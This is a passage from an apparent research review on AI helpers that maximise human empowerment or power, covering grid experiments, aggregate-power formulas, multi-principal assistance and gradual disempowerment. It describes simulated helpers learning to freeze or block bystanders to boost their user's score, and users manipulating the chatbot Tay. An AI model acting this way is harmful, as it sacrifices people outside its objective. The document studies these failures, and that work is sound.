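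The empowerment estimate is cruder than the definition. The program tries each action the user could take, then lets everyone move at random until three steps have passed, and records the user's position. After many repetitions, it calculates how much information the first action carries about the final position, assuming the user is equally likely to take any action. The result differs from full empowerment because the program doesn't look for the best way to choose actions, and from effective empowerment because it ignores what the user actually does.

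Because of the random steps, the estimate misses much of a person's control. Someone in a long corridor who must step left or right each time can reach four different places in three deliberate steps, or 2 bits of control. If the last two steps are random, the estimate is about 0.31 bits.

For each combination of abilities and objective, the researchers trained helpers on 100 generated layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the helper disempowered the bystander.

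| What the helper can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves around and shifts boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Has no body and moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For the two helpers with bodies, the gap between the objectives was only five or six percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 layouts. For the helpers without bodies, pursuing the user's goal was clearly worse for the bystander.

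The first version tested only goal-agnostic rewards and concluded that they can't be assumed to be safer than objectives that use goals. That remains true, but the later results don't support goal inference as the safer choice either. Neither objective includes the bystander, and a helper that knows exactly where the user is going has a stronger reason to move everyone else out of the way.

### How the bystanders lost out

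Sometimes the helper stood on the bystander's goal. A helper with a body occupies a cell, and on a grid of only 25 cells, some of them walls, somebody may well need that cell. Once the user is free, the helper may gain nothing more by moving. A helper without a body can't block anyone this way, which may be why the empowerment rate fell to 31% when the helper lost its body, even though it could then reach every box.

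Other helpers narrowed a passage by pushing a box into it. In their first experiments, Yang and colleagues found that disempowerment required a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent could pass through at a time. In an open space, people can walk around a badly placed box.

Making the helper weaker did not solve this problem. In the hand-designed layouts, a helper that could push boxes but not pull them couldn't undo a bad push. It helped the user less than a helper that could do both, but it disempowered the bystander about as much.

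A helper could also leave the bystander trapped, because it has a reason to move the boxes around the user but not those around anyone else. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the reference used. A random helper keeps shifting boxes and will sometimes free a trapped person by accident. Compared with that, a helper that stops once the user is free can count as disempowering the bystander without having done anything to them.

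The helper's most direct method was to freeze the bystander in place. In the hand-designed layout that allowed this, the helper did it more and more as training went on, although it was rewarded only for the user's empowerment. The more it froze the bystander, the more the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

In the later experiments, the empowerment helper froze bystanders much less often than the goal-pursuing helper did, because the two modelled the bystander differently. The goal-pursuing helper learned from episodes in which the bystander sometimes walked into the user's path, and freezing the bystander prevented this. The empowerment estimate assumed that the bystander moved at random. A bystander moving that way would get in the user's way only occasionally, so freezing them added little to the user's score.

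The low rate is therefore due in large part to a modelling error. With a more accurate model, the helper would predict when a bystander was about to enter a doorway that the user might want, and would then have a reason to hold the bystander back. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the altruistic agent makes an even simpler assumption, that all the other agents do nothing while it picks its action. It would see no benefit in freezing anyone, but only because it already treats everyone else as motionless.

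The 27% might also look better than it should because a random reference helper that can freeze people will presumably do so now and then. If one in ten of its actions were a freeze lasting four steps, the bystander would spend about a third of the episode frozen. A trained helper that seldom froze anyone would compare well with that even if it blocked a few passages. Comparing the trained helper with one that does nothing would show how much of the 27% depends on the reference.

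### Adding the bystander's power to the reward

An obvious remedy is to reward the helper for both people's empowerment:

maximise J_U(π) + J_B(π)

Here J_U is the user's expected empowerment over the episode. Yang and colleagues calculate each person's empowerment separately, add the two, and call the sum *joint empowerment*. They credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose earlier measure of that name instead treats a team's combined actions as if one agent had taken them.

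The researchers tested it on 106 layouts in which a helper that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. These came from a set of 110, so the problem had appeared in 96% of the set, far more often than in the main experiments. The rate was so high because all 110 were variations on the hallway layout, which the researchers had designed to show the problem. They differed only in the positions of the goals and of a key that people had to collect first. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the helper from pushing the box there.

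The 96% figure means that moving the goals hardly ever removes the problem from this floor plan. It is little evidence of how common the problem is on other floor plans, because the 106 layouts all share this one and are closer to a single case repeated 106 times. The main table is a better guide because its walls and boxes are randomly generated.

With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in about half of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The reported share with a rise is 52%, but the appendix to the first version gives the counts the other way round, with a rise in 51 layouts and none in 55, which would make the share 48%.

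Where the bystander gained, their empowerment at the end of training was only about 2% higher than with a random helper. In the remaining layouts it was 0.6% lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The joint objective thus mostly prevented a loss and did not make the bystander much more powerful. The researchers had expected worse, predicting that it wouldn't prevent disempowerment.

Across the 106 layouts, the user's empowerment rose significantly less with the joint helper than with a helper devoted to them alone. The user also earned significantly less reward, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original hallway layout, however, both people still had more empowerment and more reward with the joint helper than with a random one. Two people sharing a helper might find this trade-off reasonable, but a user who expected a helper of their own would be disappointed.

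Earlier in 2025, the same three researchers had written in a conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, that such extensions let a helper "empower one person without harming another". The layout results broadly support that claim, though the user may still lose something.

Adding the two scores also doesn't rule out disempowerment. Suppose an action would raise the user's empowerment from 1 bit to 3 and lower the bystander's from 2 bits to 1. The total would rise from 3 bits to 4, so the helper would do it. The sum works well when the helper can serve the user equally well without hurting the bystander, as in the hallway, where even a tiny weight on the bystander's empowerment would have been enough. It is less helpful when the user gains from the bystander's loss, because the helper's choice then depends on how the designer weighs the user against the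 bystander.

The sum can also be hard to compute in practice, because the helper has to know what actions each bystander can take. That is easy with two simulated people on a grid, but much harder in a hospital corridor.

### Losing power and being harmed

Losing empowerment does not always harm a bystander. Suppose a bystander has four exits and only ever wants to use exit C. If a helper blocks one of the others, the bystander's empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 1.58, though they may never notice. If it blocks C and opens a new exit, their empowerment stays at 2 bits, but they have lost the only exit they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed that empowerment can be high even for someone who has no chance of reaching any goal. The rates in the main table could therefore overstate the harm in some layouts and miss it in others. In the first version's experiments, however, bystanders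 lost reward as well as empowerment.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a measure that is closer to harm. Their agent has its own task and also earns reward according to how well others can expect to do after it has finished. One version adds this term to the agent's reward at the end of its task:

Σ P(V) × min[V(end), V(start)]

V is one possible account of how good a state is for the others, P(V) is the probability that this account is correct, and the sum runs over all possible accounts. The agent loses reward if it leaves people worse off than at the start, but gains nothing by leaving them better off. A helper penalized in this way for leaving the bystander worse off would have had a reason to step aside in the hallway instead of pushing the box.

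The baseline here is the starting state rather than a random helper, so failing to free someone who was already trapped wouldn't count against the helper being judged. But that helper needs some idea of what other people value, which aiming for empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

In another example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its entire shift, long after it has stopped needing it, so other agents who need the tool have to wait. An agent that takes their rewards into account would weigh that delay against the effort of returning the tool. The Disempower-Grid helper that never pulled the box back made much the same mistake.

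Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that some other methods for avoiding side effects consider only the agent's own future abilities. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) justifies one of these methods on the grounds that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. This is a good reason not to break things, but a helper that can pull the box back at any time has kept its own future tasks open. A penalty based on those tasks might therefore do little for a bystander shut in behind the box today.

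### From the grid to a shared house

The program that generates the layouts looks for a starting cell with few open neighbours, puts the user there and adds boxes to trap them. It then keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the user starts with a lot to gain from moving boxes and the bystander starts with a lot to lose. This is a sensible way to look for a problem but a poor way to estimate how common it is, so the rates are not a good estimate of the chance that a household robot will disempower somebody. They also measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much they lost.

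The three-step horizon could push the results in the other direction. If a box cuts a bystander off from the far side of the grid but leaves the nearby cells open, the bystander can still be in as many places three steps later, so the estimate will show almost no loss. It would also miss losses unrelated to position, such as being unable to open a cupboard. A helper with a longer horizon might find more reasons to keep passages open for the user, which would help everyone who uses them, but it might also find more ways to gain at the bystander's expense.

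The simulated people behave much more passively than real ones. In the first version, the researchers trained the user and the bystander alongside a random helper and then fixed their behaviour. The later version's path planners can find a way round an obstacle, but they can't ask the helper to move, complain to the user or switch the helper off. A real bystander who found a robot standing on the spot they wanted would probably say something. Speaking up would solve many of the problems in the grid if the helper responds to people other than its user. It would help less when the bystander doesn't know that a helper is responsible.

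That could easily happen with software. Suppose an assistant reserves all eight free slots for a shared meeting room so that its user can decide later which one to take. The user has a guaranteed choice of eight slots, or 3 bits, and will use one. Their colleagues see only that the room is fully booked. The trade-off is the same as in the hallway and doesn't depend on boxes or walls, but no one appears to have run an experiment of this kind with language-model agents. Yang and colleagues list settings that don't involve movement as future work.

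No one appears to have independently repeated the grid experiments as of early December 2026. Training a helper with one objective on one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so the 800 runs behind the main table would take only roughly 40 hours. The most useful changes would be to use a helper that does nothing as the reference, lengthen the horizon, and estimate empowerment using the bystander's real behaviour, which would show whether the empowerment helper still seldom freezes people.

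Related work from 2026 mostly does not study bystanders. Oberman cites the finding in passing but models only one person and one adviser. Sharma and colleagues measured effects on the person using an assistant and left for future work cases in which one user disempowers another through AI. The objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* includes everyone's power, but the paper is purely theoretical and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

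## Whose power should count, and how should gains and losses be weighed?

In an experiment on a five-by-five grid, Yang and colleagues rewarded a helper for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. This meant deciding that two people counted and that a bit of empowerment had equal weight for each. A designer whose helper works outside such a grid also has to decide who else counts, and when one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

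### Who is in the set

The candidates include the user, the company that built the helper, the organisation that pays for it, strangers it affects, people not yet born, groups acting together, and other AI systems.

Even the user can be hard to identify. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe someone who buys a monitoring system for an elderly parent. The buyer wants the parent to be safe, but the parent may care more about privacy. A helper that empowers the buyer will report what the parent does, while one that empowers the parent will let them turn the reports off. In another example, software rejects job applications from people who aren't its users and may not know it exists. London and Heidari leave open who should count because they think it depends on the context, but they would give priority to disadvantaged communities.

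Developers and users can also want different things, and users can disagree among themselves. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Its creators wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users mostly wanted entertainment. Some users wanted offensive entertainment, and within a day they had taught Tay to make racist comments.

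*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives equal weight to every human in the helper's model of the world, so the user and the owner get no extra weight. AI systems, including the helper, have no weight, and a company or trade union counts only through its members. Future people count because the objective covers later times as well as the present.

### Power over other people

Two colleagues who both like a cool office have no conflict over the temperature. They can still conflict over power, because power depends on what each could do if they wanted something else, and they can't both have the final say over the thermostat.

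Suppose Ann and Ben are each equally likely to want the office warm or cool. If Ann controls the thermostat, she always gets her way, and Ben gets his only when they agree, which is half the time. Counting only these two goals, with ζ = 2, Ann's individual power is log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit and Ben's is log₂ (0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit. If a daily coin toss decides who controls it, each of them gets their way 75% of the time and has about 0.17 bits. The coin toss lowers Ann's power and raises Ben's, although on average they still get their way 75% of the time.

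Some power consists almost entirely of control over someone else. London and Heidari describe domination as the opposite of assistance. In domination, one person has so much control over another's information or circumstances that the second does whatever the first wants, whether or not it fits the second's own values.

Some users want power in order to do harm. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, accept that empowering a user can be dangerous in itself, for example if it helps them plan an attack. Lawful power can also leave other people worse off. The right to be forgotten lets someone have information about themselves erased, which limits what others can publish or find.

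### Three rules for two people

The simplest way to combine people's power is to add it up. Another is to put the worst-off first, which means choosing whatever leaves the least powerful person with the most power and looking at the next person only to break a tie. Heitzig and Potham use a rule that falls between the two. Their score for *aggregate power* is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is a person's individual power and the sum runs over everyone. The parameter ξ, which must be greater than zero, sets how strongly the helper avoids inequality.

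When ξ = 1, for example, someone who can reliably attain n goals adds 1/n to the sum, which the helper tries to keep small. Raising a person from one attainable goal to two lowers the sum by 0.5, while raising someone from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.005.

| Power of the two people | Plain sum | P (ξ = 1) | P (ξ = 2) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 0 bits | 3 | −0.17 | −0.02 | 0 |
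| 1 bit and 1 bit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 bits and 1 bit | 5 | 0.83 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1.5 bits and 1.5 bits | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

A helper prefers 3 and 0 bits to 1 and 1 if it maximises the plain sum, but has the opposite preference under the other rules. The last two rows show where the other rules differ. With ξ = 1, the helper accepts some inequality if the more powerful person gains enough, so it prefers 4 and 1 to 1.5 and 1.5. With ξ = 2, it narrowly prefers the equal arrangement. As ξ grows, its choices approach those of a helper that puts the worst-off first.

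Because power in bits is the logarithm of the number of options, even a plain sum of agents' power gives some protection to those with little power. Losing one of two options counts as much as losing 500 of 1,000.

### The axioms behind the score

Heitzig and Potham derived this formula from axioms, as they did individual power. Four of them express most of its ethical content:

- *Anonymity*: the score depends on how much power people have, not on who has it.
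- *Disempowerment focus*: adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged.
- *Inequality aversion*: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score, as long as the first doesn't end up with less than the second.
- *Limited trade-off*: some losses to one person are so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

The remaining axioms are more technical. For example, the score must rise whenever anyone's power rises, and people unaffected by a choice must not influence which option ranks higher.

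Together, the axioms require the helper to sum −2^(−ξI) over all people. Each person's term rises towards zero as they gain power but never reaches it, which limits how much their gains can add to the total. Without such a limit, a large enough gain to one person could justify any loss to another, which would violate the limited trade-off axiom.

### Taking away someone's last choice

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calculates how much this protects a person with only one choice left. Suppose k + 1 people each have 1 bit of power, meaning each can choose between two options. The helper could take that choice away from one person and give the other k people as much power as it likes.

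Before the change, the sum in the formula is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards it is more than 1, because the person with 0 bits adds 2⁰ = 1 on their own. The helper will therefore never make this trade if (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, which means

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 and linked this protection to the idea of minimal individual rights. But the right is very weak at ξ = 1, because k is only 1 and the protection holds against gains to one other person but not to two. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits, losing their choice, and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + 2 × 2^(−3) = 1.25, so the helper makes the trade.

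Protecting someone's last choice against gains to about eight billion other people would require a ξ of about 33. At that value, the helper would in practice put the worst-off first, since a person with half a bit less power than someone else would weigh about 93,000 times as much in the sum.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and in some cases it is. Even at ξ = 1, the helper would cut one person's power from 10 bits to 5, or from about 1,000 options to 32, to raise someone else's from 0 bits to 0.05.

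This comes close to a common objection to equality as a goal, that it can favour *levelling down*, or making some people worse off when nobody gains. The formula avoids levelling down in this strict sense. For example, 3 and 0 bits score −0.17, which is higher than the −1 for 0 and 0 bits. The formula favours making someone worse off only if someone else gains, but that gain can be tiny.

### Handing over something dangerous

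Heitzig and Potham expect their helper to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but they offer no formal analysis of this and leave the study of power over other people to future work. Their formula allows a rough check of that expectation.

Suppose two people have 2 bits each. A tool would raise one person's power to 3 bits, but there is a probability q that this person will use it to leave the other with nothing. If the helper looks at a single later moment and averages over what might happen, the sum at ξ = 1 is

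- without the tool: 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5
- with the tool: 1/8 + (1 − q)/4 + q

The helper hands over the tool if q is less than 1 in 6. Under the plain sum the limit would be 1 in 2, and with ξ = 3 it is about 1 in 70, which still seems far too high for a weapon. The limit falls as more people are at risk. If the tool could leave ten people with nothing at once, the limit at ξ = 1 would be 1 in 60.

Estimating q is also a problem. A strictly goal-agnostic helper has to average over all the goals people might have. If one possible goal in 100 involves poisoning somebody, the helper would use the same 1% for a cook as for someone who has just announced a plan to poison a colleague. To tell them apart, it would have to go back to inferring goals.

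### Later moments and uncertain futures

Aggregate power, P, describes one moment. Heitzig and Potham score a whole future by adding up 2^(−ηP) over all later moments, where a smaller total is better. The parameter η sets how strongly the helper prefers steady power to ups and downs, and a similar parameter, ρ, sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty about which future will happen.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, people's power a century from now counts about 37% as much as power today. One of the axioms requires this discounting, so the objective always gives people not yet born less weight than those alive today.

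The helper also combines people's power at each moment before it combines moments. Suppose that each day one person has 2 bits of power and another has 1, and they take turns having more. The score at every moment is the same as it would be if one person always had 2 bits and the other always had 1, so the helper can't distinguish taking turns from permanent inequality.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that scores each person's whole life before combining the scores across people. A helper built this way would prefer taking turns if ξ were greater than 1. They kept the original order mostly for practical reasons, including that it gives a score for aggregate power at the present moment.

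### Comparing people and changing how many there are

All of these rules require comparing one person's power with another's. Heitzig and Potham argue this is easier than comparing happiness. Capabilities never exceed 1, so nobody can claim most of the helper's attention by having unusually intense feelings.

But the scores also depend on how many goals the helper lists for each person. Suppose it lists four goals for one person and 64 for another, and each person can reliably achieve all of theirs. The first person then has 2 bits of power and the second has 6. The helper will treat the first person as disadvantaged, although the only difference may be that its model of that person is less detailed.

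The score also depends on the number of people, because each person adds to the sum. With ξ = 1, one person with 2 bits gives P = 2, while two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. A helper that could influence the size of the population would therefore have a reason to prevent births. It might even have a reason to favor deaths, unless the designer kept the dead in the sum with no power. A plain sum has the opposite bias, since it rises with every additional person who has any power.

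Heitzig and Potham's formal model avoids the problem by keeping the set of people fixed, but they expect such questions to arise when a helper works on a very large scale. They also expect disputes about who counts as human. Including AI systems would make these problems worse, because anyone with enough computers can copy them. A million idle copies with no power would add a million to the sum, and the helper would attend to them before almost anyone else. Under the plain sum, a million capable copies would dominate the total instead.

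### Combining what people want

A designer could avoid some of these problems by combining people's preferences. A *multi-principal assistance game* extends the assistance game to several people with different rewards. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, the helper first watches each person act, infers what each of them wants, and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. It could instead maximise the lowest reward, so the designer still has to choose between maximising the sum and putting the worst-off first.

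For example, a helper that combines preferences would choose the temperature on a thermostat, while one that combines power would decide who can change it.

People who know that the helper is learning from them have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one person wants the temperature at 18 degrees, another wants 22, and the helper chooses the average of what they seem to want. If both are honest, the helper chooses 20, but the second person can get 22 by pretending to want 26. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a person can quickly calculate the best exaggeration against a widely used family of learning methods.

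Changing the method won't remove the problem. A 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that a method can be immune to this kind of gaming only if it limits the result to two options, lets one person decide, or chooses at random between rules like these.

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is for the helper to learn from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. Someone who sets their own office to 26 degrees to mislead the helper has to sit in the heat. If people care enough about these direct consequences, honesty is always their best strategy. In a vote between three people on three options, a third of possible preferences gave a voter a reason to vote strategically. The share fell to a ninth when voters cared as much about the direct consequences of their vote as about the result. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have avoided its problem if it had learned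 from people's work accounts instead of anonymous tweets.

Their remedy doesn't give the helper all the information it needs. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The second option has the highest total, 0.8, but it is neither person's favourite, so a helper that sees only what people choose for themselves may never discover it.

A helper that tries to increase people's power without estimating their goals can't be misled about what they want, but it could be misled about what they can do. If it gives priority to the least powerful, people have a reason to look weak, for example by hiding a spare key or pretending not to know how something works.

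### Which abilities matter

The capability approach, which inspired individual power, doesn't treat all abilities alike. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten that everyone has a right to: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment.

London and Heidari turn this approach into a formal model for AI. What a person can do and be depends on their resources, their characteristics and the society they live in. For example, a two-storey house that is safe shelter for someone with strong legs may not be safe for the same person at 85.

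Because of these differences, an equal split of resources doesn't always produce equal power. Suppose a helper has six units of money to divide between two people. Each unit gives one person 1 bit of power but gives the other, who has a disability, half a bit.

| Rule | Units (first person, second person) | Resulting power |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 and 0 | 6 bits and 0 bits |
| P (ξ = 1) | 2.67 and 3.33 | 2.67 bits and 1.67 bits |
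| Worst-off first | 2 and 4 | 2 bits and 2 bits |

London and Heidari object to putting every part of a person's life on one scale, so they don't use a rule of this kind. They set a minimum for each of the central capabilities and two conditions for an AI system's effect on a person. The system must leave the person at least one way of living that meets all the minimums. It must also leave them something at least as good as each of their best life plans, judged by their own considered values.

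London and Heidari's distinction between weak and meaningful benefits addresses the problem of useless options. They call a benefit weak if it only lets a person do something new. A voice-controlled speaker, for example, lets people start music without picking up a phone, but this makes little difference to most people's lives. A meaningful benefit improves one of the central capabilities or a person's best life plans. By that standard, a helper that gives someone seven useless switches provides at most a weak benefit.

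The conditions are less clear when two people's interests conflict. Suppose having less than 1 bit of power puts a person below the minimum. Moving two people from 1 bit each to 3 bits and 0 bits would then be wrong, however much the first person gained. But the reverse change might also be wrong if the first person lost one of their best life plans. London and Heidari say that people may not pursue a life plan that restricts others' basic entitlements, but their formal conditions apply to one person at a time. The conditions therefore don't determine which of two people a helper should help when both are below the minimum and it can help only one.

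Heitzig and Potham object that the approach requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. London and Heidari agree that a computer shouldn't apply their conditions automatically, at least for now. They wrote the conditions to help designers and ethicists discuss a system before anyone builds it. But Heitzig and Potham's measure also needs a list, and a short list of basic capabilities at least makes it easy to see what is missing.

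### One helper each

All these rules assume that a single helper serves everyone, but people are more likely to have their own. Suppose two colleagues share the meeting room with eight free slots, and each has an assistant that can book it. If both assistants leave the slots open, each colleague can choose almost any of them, which gives each nearly 3 bits of power. If only one assistant reserves slots, it takes all eight. If both reserve as many as they can, each colleague gets four slots, or 2 bits.

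Each assistant serves its own user better by reserving slots, whatever the other assistant does. Both colleagues therefore end up with about half the choice they could have had, even though each assistant pursued its user's power as intended. A single helper that maximised the colleagues' combined power would have left the slots open.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar could happen to a whole society. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage. This could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions correctly.

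They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and materials. Heitzig and Potham's score would fall in the absolute case but could rise in the relative one, because it bases individual power on how many goals a person can attain, not on their share of influence.

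Competition makes either outcome harder to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. A helper that gave strangers the same weight as its user might similarly lose customers, because a buyer would often do better with one that reserved all the slots.

Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition. Delegates alone wouldn't be enough, because the two booking assistants are delegates of this kind. They would also need a way to reach and keep agreements, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in tools for collective bargaining.

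Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. But people have historically organised against technologies and changed how societies used them. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expecting disempowerment could therefore provoke a conflict long before any disempowerment happened.

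The objection is serious, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, and that governments with AI police and soldiers would have less to fear from protest. Neither paper measures how strong these forces are, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Gamba and colleagues offer some historical evidence from earlier software that acted for its users. In early spam filtering, volunteers and small operators shared public lists of known spammers and argued openly about who belonged on them. Large email providers later replaced these lists with private systems trained on data that only they had. Most people's inboxes improved, but users and small operators lost the means to challenge the rules together. Gamba and colleagues say they can't tell from their cases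 whether the improvement required this loss. Ad blocking suggests that such a loss may not always be necessary, since a blocker that relies on community-maintained lists still works fully in Firefox and blocks far more than Chrome's built-in filter.

A score based on individual power would probably rise after the change in spam filtering. No single user could do much about the rules even at the start, so nobody's individual power over them fell much. People lost a power they had only as a group. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that a helper could also measure the power of groups to attain shared goals. This would capture the loss, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of people, and twenty people can already form more than a million.

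Companies are already deciding what personal AI agents will be able to do. Most major providers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting agents to outside services. It affects which tools an agent can use and what data it can pass on. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, but the foundation that now manages it has a governing board of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gamba and colleagues point out that users' organisations have no formal standing there and no procedure for challenging a decision that harms them.

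## Should power be the helper's goal, a limit on it, or something to monitor?

Most of the helpers discussed so far maximise someone's power. A designer could instead give the helper a different task and forbid it to reduce people's power, or leave power out of its instructions and let operators measure it. The choice matters most when the measure of power is flawed, because a helper that maximises it will tend to find the flaw. A limit affects the helper only when an action would cross it, and monitoring changes nothing until somebody acts on the results.

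### Favouring better actions without always taking the best

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes power the goal but softens the maximising. For each available action a in state s, the helper calculates Q(s, a), a score in bits for the long-term power people would have if it took that action. It then picks an action at random, with

probability of a = 2^(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ 2^(β × Q(s, b))

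where the sum runs over every available action b. Here β describes the helper, not the user. At β = 0 the helper ignores the scores. If one action scores 1 bit more than another, the helper picks it twice as often at β = 1 and 1,024 times as often at β = 10.

The helper more often takes actions it correctly rates as bad when β is low, and actions that only look good because of an error in its model or its measure when β is high. Suppose it has 99 ordinary actions that score 5 bits, a harmful one that correctly scores 2, and another harmful one that scores 8 because of an error.

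| β | Takes the action it knows is bad | Takes the action it has overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.12% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 39% |
| 4 | Almost never | 98% |

No value of β avoids both mistakes, and the paper doesn't recommend one. The percentages are also per choice, so the risk grows as the helper makes more choices. At β = 1, a helper that faced this choice 1,000 times would have a 69% chance of taking the action it knows is bad at least once, and the harm would be permanent if nobody could undo it.

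Because the score uses a logarithm, moving all the consequences of a choice further into the future lowers every score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. With an ordinary discounted reward, the differences between scores would shrink, and the helper would become less careful about distant harm.

### Asking again and promising ahead

Individual power includes a model of the user's mistakes, which gives the helper a reason to check its orders. Suppose a user wants the helper to do either A or B but names the wrong one 10% of the time. The helper acts only after hearing the same answer k times in a row (one order and k − 1 confirmations). If the answers don't match, the user and helper start again.

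All k answers are right with probability p = 0.9^k and all are wrong with probability 0.1^k. Otherwise, with probability q = 1 − p − 0.1^k, the user has to repeat the process. Each answer takes one step, so with a discount of γ = 0.99 per step, the user's capability for either goal is

C = γ^k × p / (1 − γ^k × q)

For k = 2, this is 0.9801 × 0.81 / (1 − 0.9801 × 0.18), or about 0.964.

| Confirmations after the order | Chance of the wrong result | Capability |
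|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.941 |

The helper does best by hearing the command twice, so it asks for confirmation once. A second confirmation would prevent a few more errors, but not enough to justify the delay. The helper would ask for two confirmations if either waiting mattered less (γ = 0.999) or the user erred 20% of the time. But it wouldn't ask at all if the user erred 49% of the time, because such a user would keep failing to confirm correct orders.

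Heitzig and Potham give another reason for the helper to ask before an irreversible action. Waiting preserves the user's chance to change their mind. The helper still obeys eventually, because if it never carried out the user's orders, the user couldn't reach the goals behind them. A helper that maximises empowerment measured in bits has no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for mistakes.

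The calculation treats each mistake as an independent slip, such as misspeaking, which people usually notice when the helper asks. But a person who has misunderstood what A involves will confirm it every time.

The same objective rewards the helper for making commitments. Suppose a user has to catch a train and can take a bus, which arrives in time 80% of the time, or wait for the helper to drive them. The helper would certainly come, but the user thinks there is only a 70% chance of that, so they take the bus. If the helper can make a binding commitment to come, the user waits for it, and their capability rises from 0.8 to 1, even though the helper would have come without the commitment.

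Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple model, a fully maximising helper never loses by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed. The proof assumes a perfectly rational user who takes seriously every action the helper has not ruled out. Nobody could listen to a full description of a complicated policy, so they also consider a helper with a few buttons, each committing it to a different policy. The helper would choose the policies so that, whatever the user's goal, one of the buttons would serve it fairly well. Such a helper would look much like an ordinary assistant that follows instructions.

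### Learning goals along the way

An ordinary assistant also learns what its user tends to want. Heitzig and Potham's compromise between the two approaches weights each goal by how likely the user is to have it. With ζ = 2, individual power becomes

I(s) = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(s, g)²

where p(g) is the probability that the user has goal g. Suppose the helper can either give the user a 60% chance of reaching whichever of four exits they want, or make exit C certain and block the rest. Inside the logarithm, the first option is worth 0.36 whatever the probabilities, and the second is worth p(C). Before the helper has learned anything, p(C) is 0.25, so it keeps all four exits available.

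Then the user takes a step that is twice as likely if they want C as if they want any other exit. This raises p(C) to 0.4, and the helper blocks the other three exits, although the user probably wants one of them. A helper that maximised the user's chance of success would have waited until p(C) passed 0.6. The hybrid's preference for reliable outcomes therefore makes it act on its guesses early, and early guesses caused the misplaced blocks in Du and colleagues' grid. A designer could reduce the problem by slowing the learning or by moving ζ closer to 1.

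### A rule against reducing people's power

A designer who trusts goal inference for everyday help could use power only as a limit, as Heitzig and Potham suggest in an appendix. The helper would assist its current user, for example by playing an assistance game, but could take only actions that aren't expected to lower people's power in the long run.

The rule reuses the discounted total of 2^(−ηP) from their objective, where smaller is better. An action is permissible if its expected total is no larger than the total for a future in which aggregate power stays at today's level, P, forever:

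expected total after the action ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γ)

Suppose a user has 2 bits of power, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9, so the limit is 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5. The helper wants to close a road for repairs, which will cut the user's power to 1 bit during the work and raise it to 3 bits afterwards. The helper may go ahead if the work takes three steps, because the total is about 2.27, but not if it takes four, because the total is then about 2.54.

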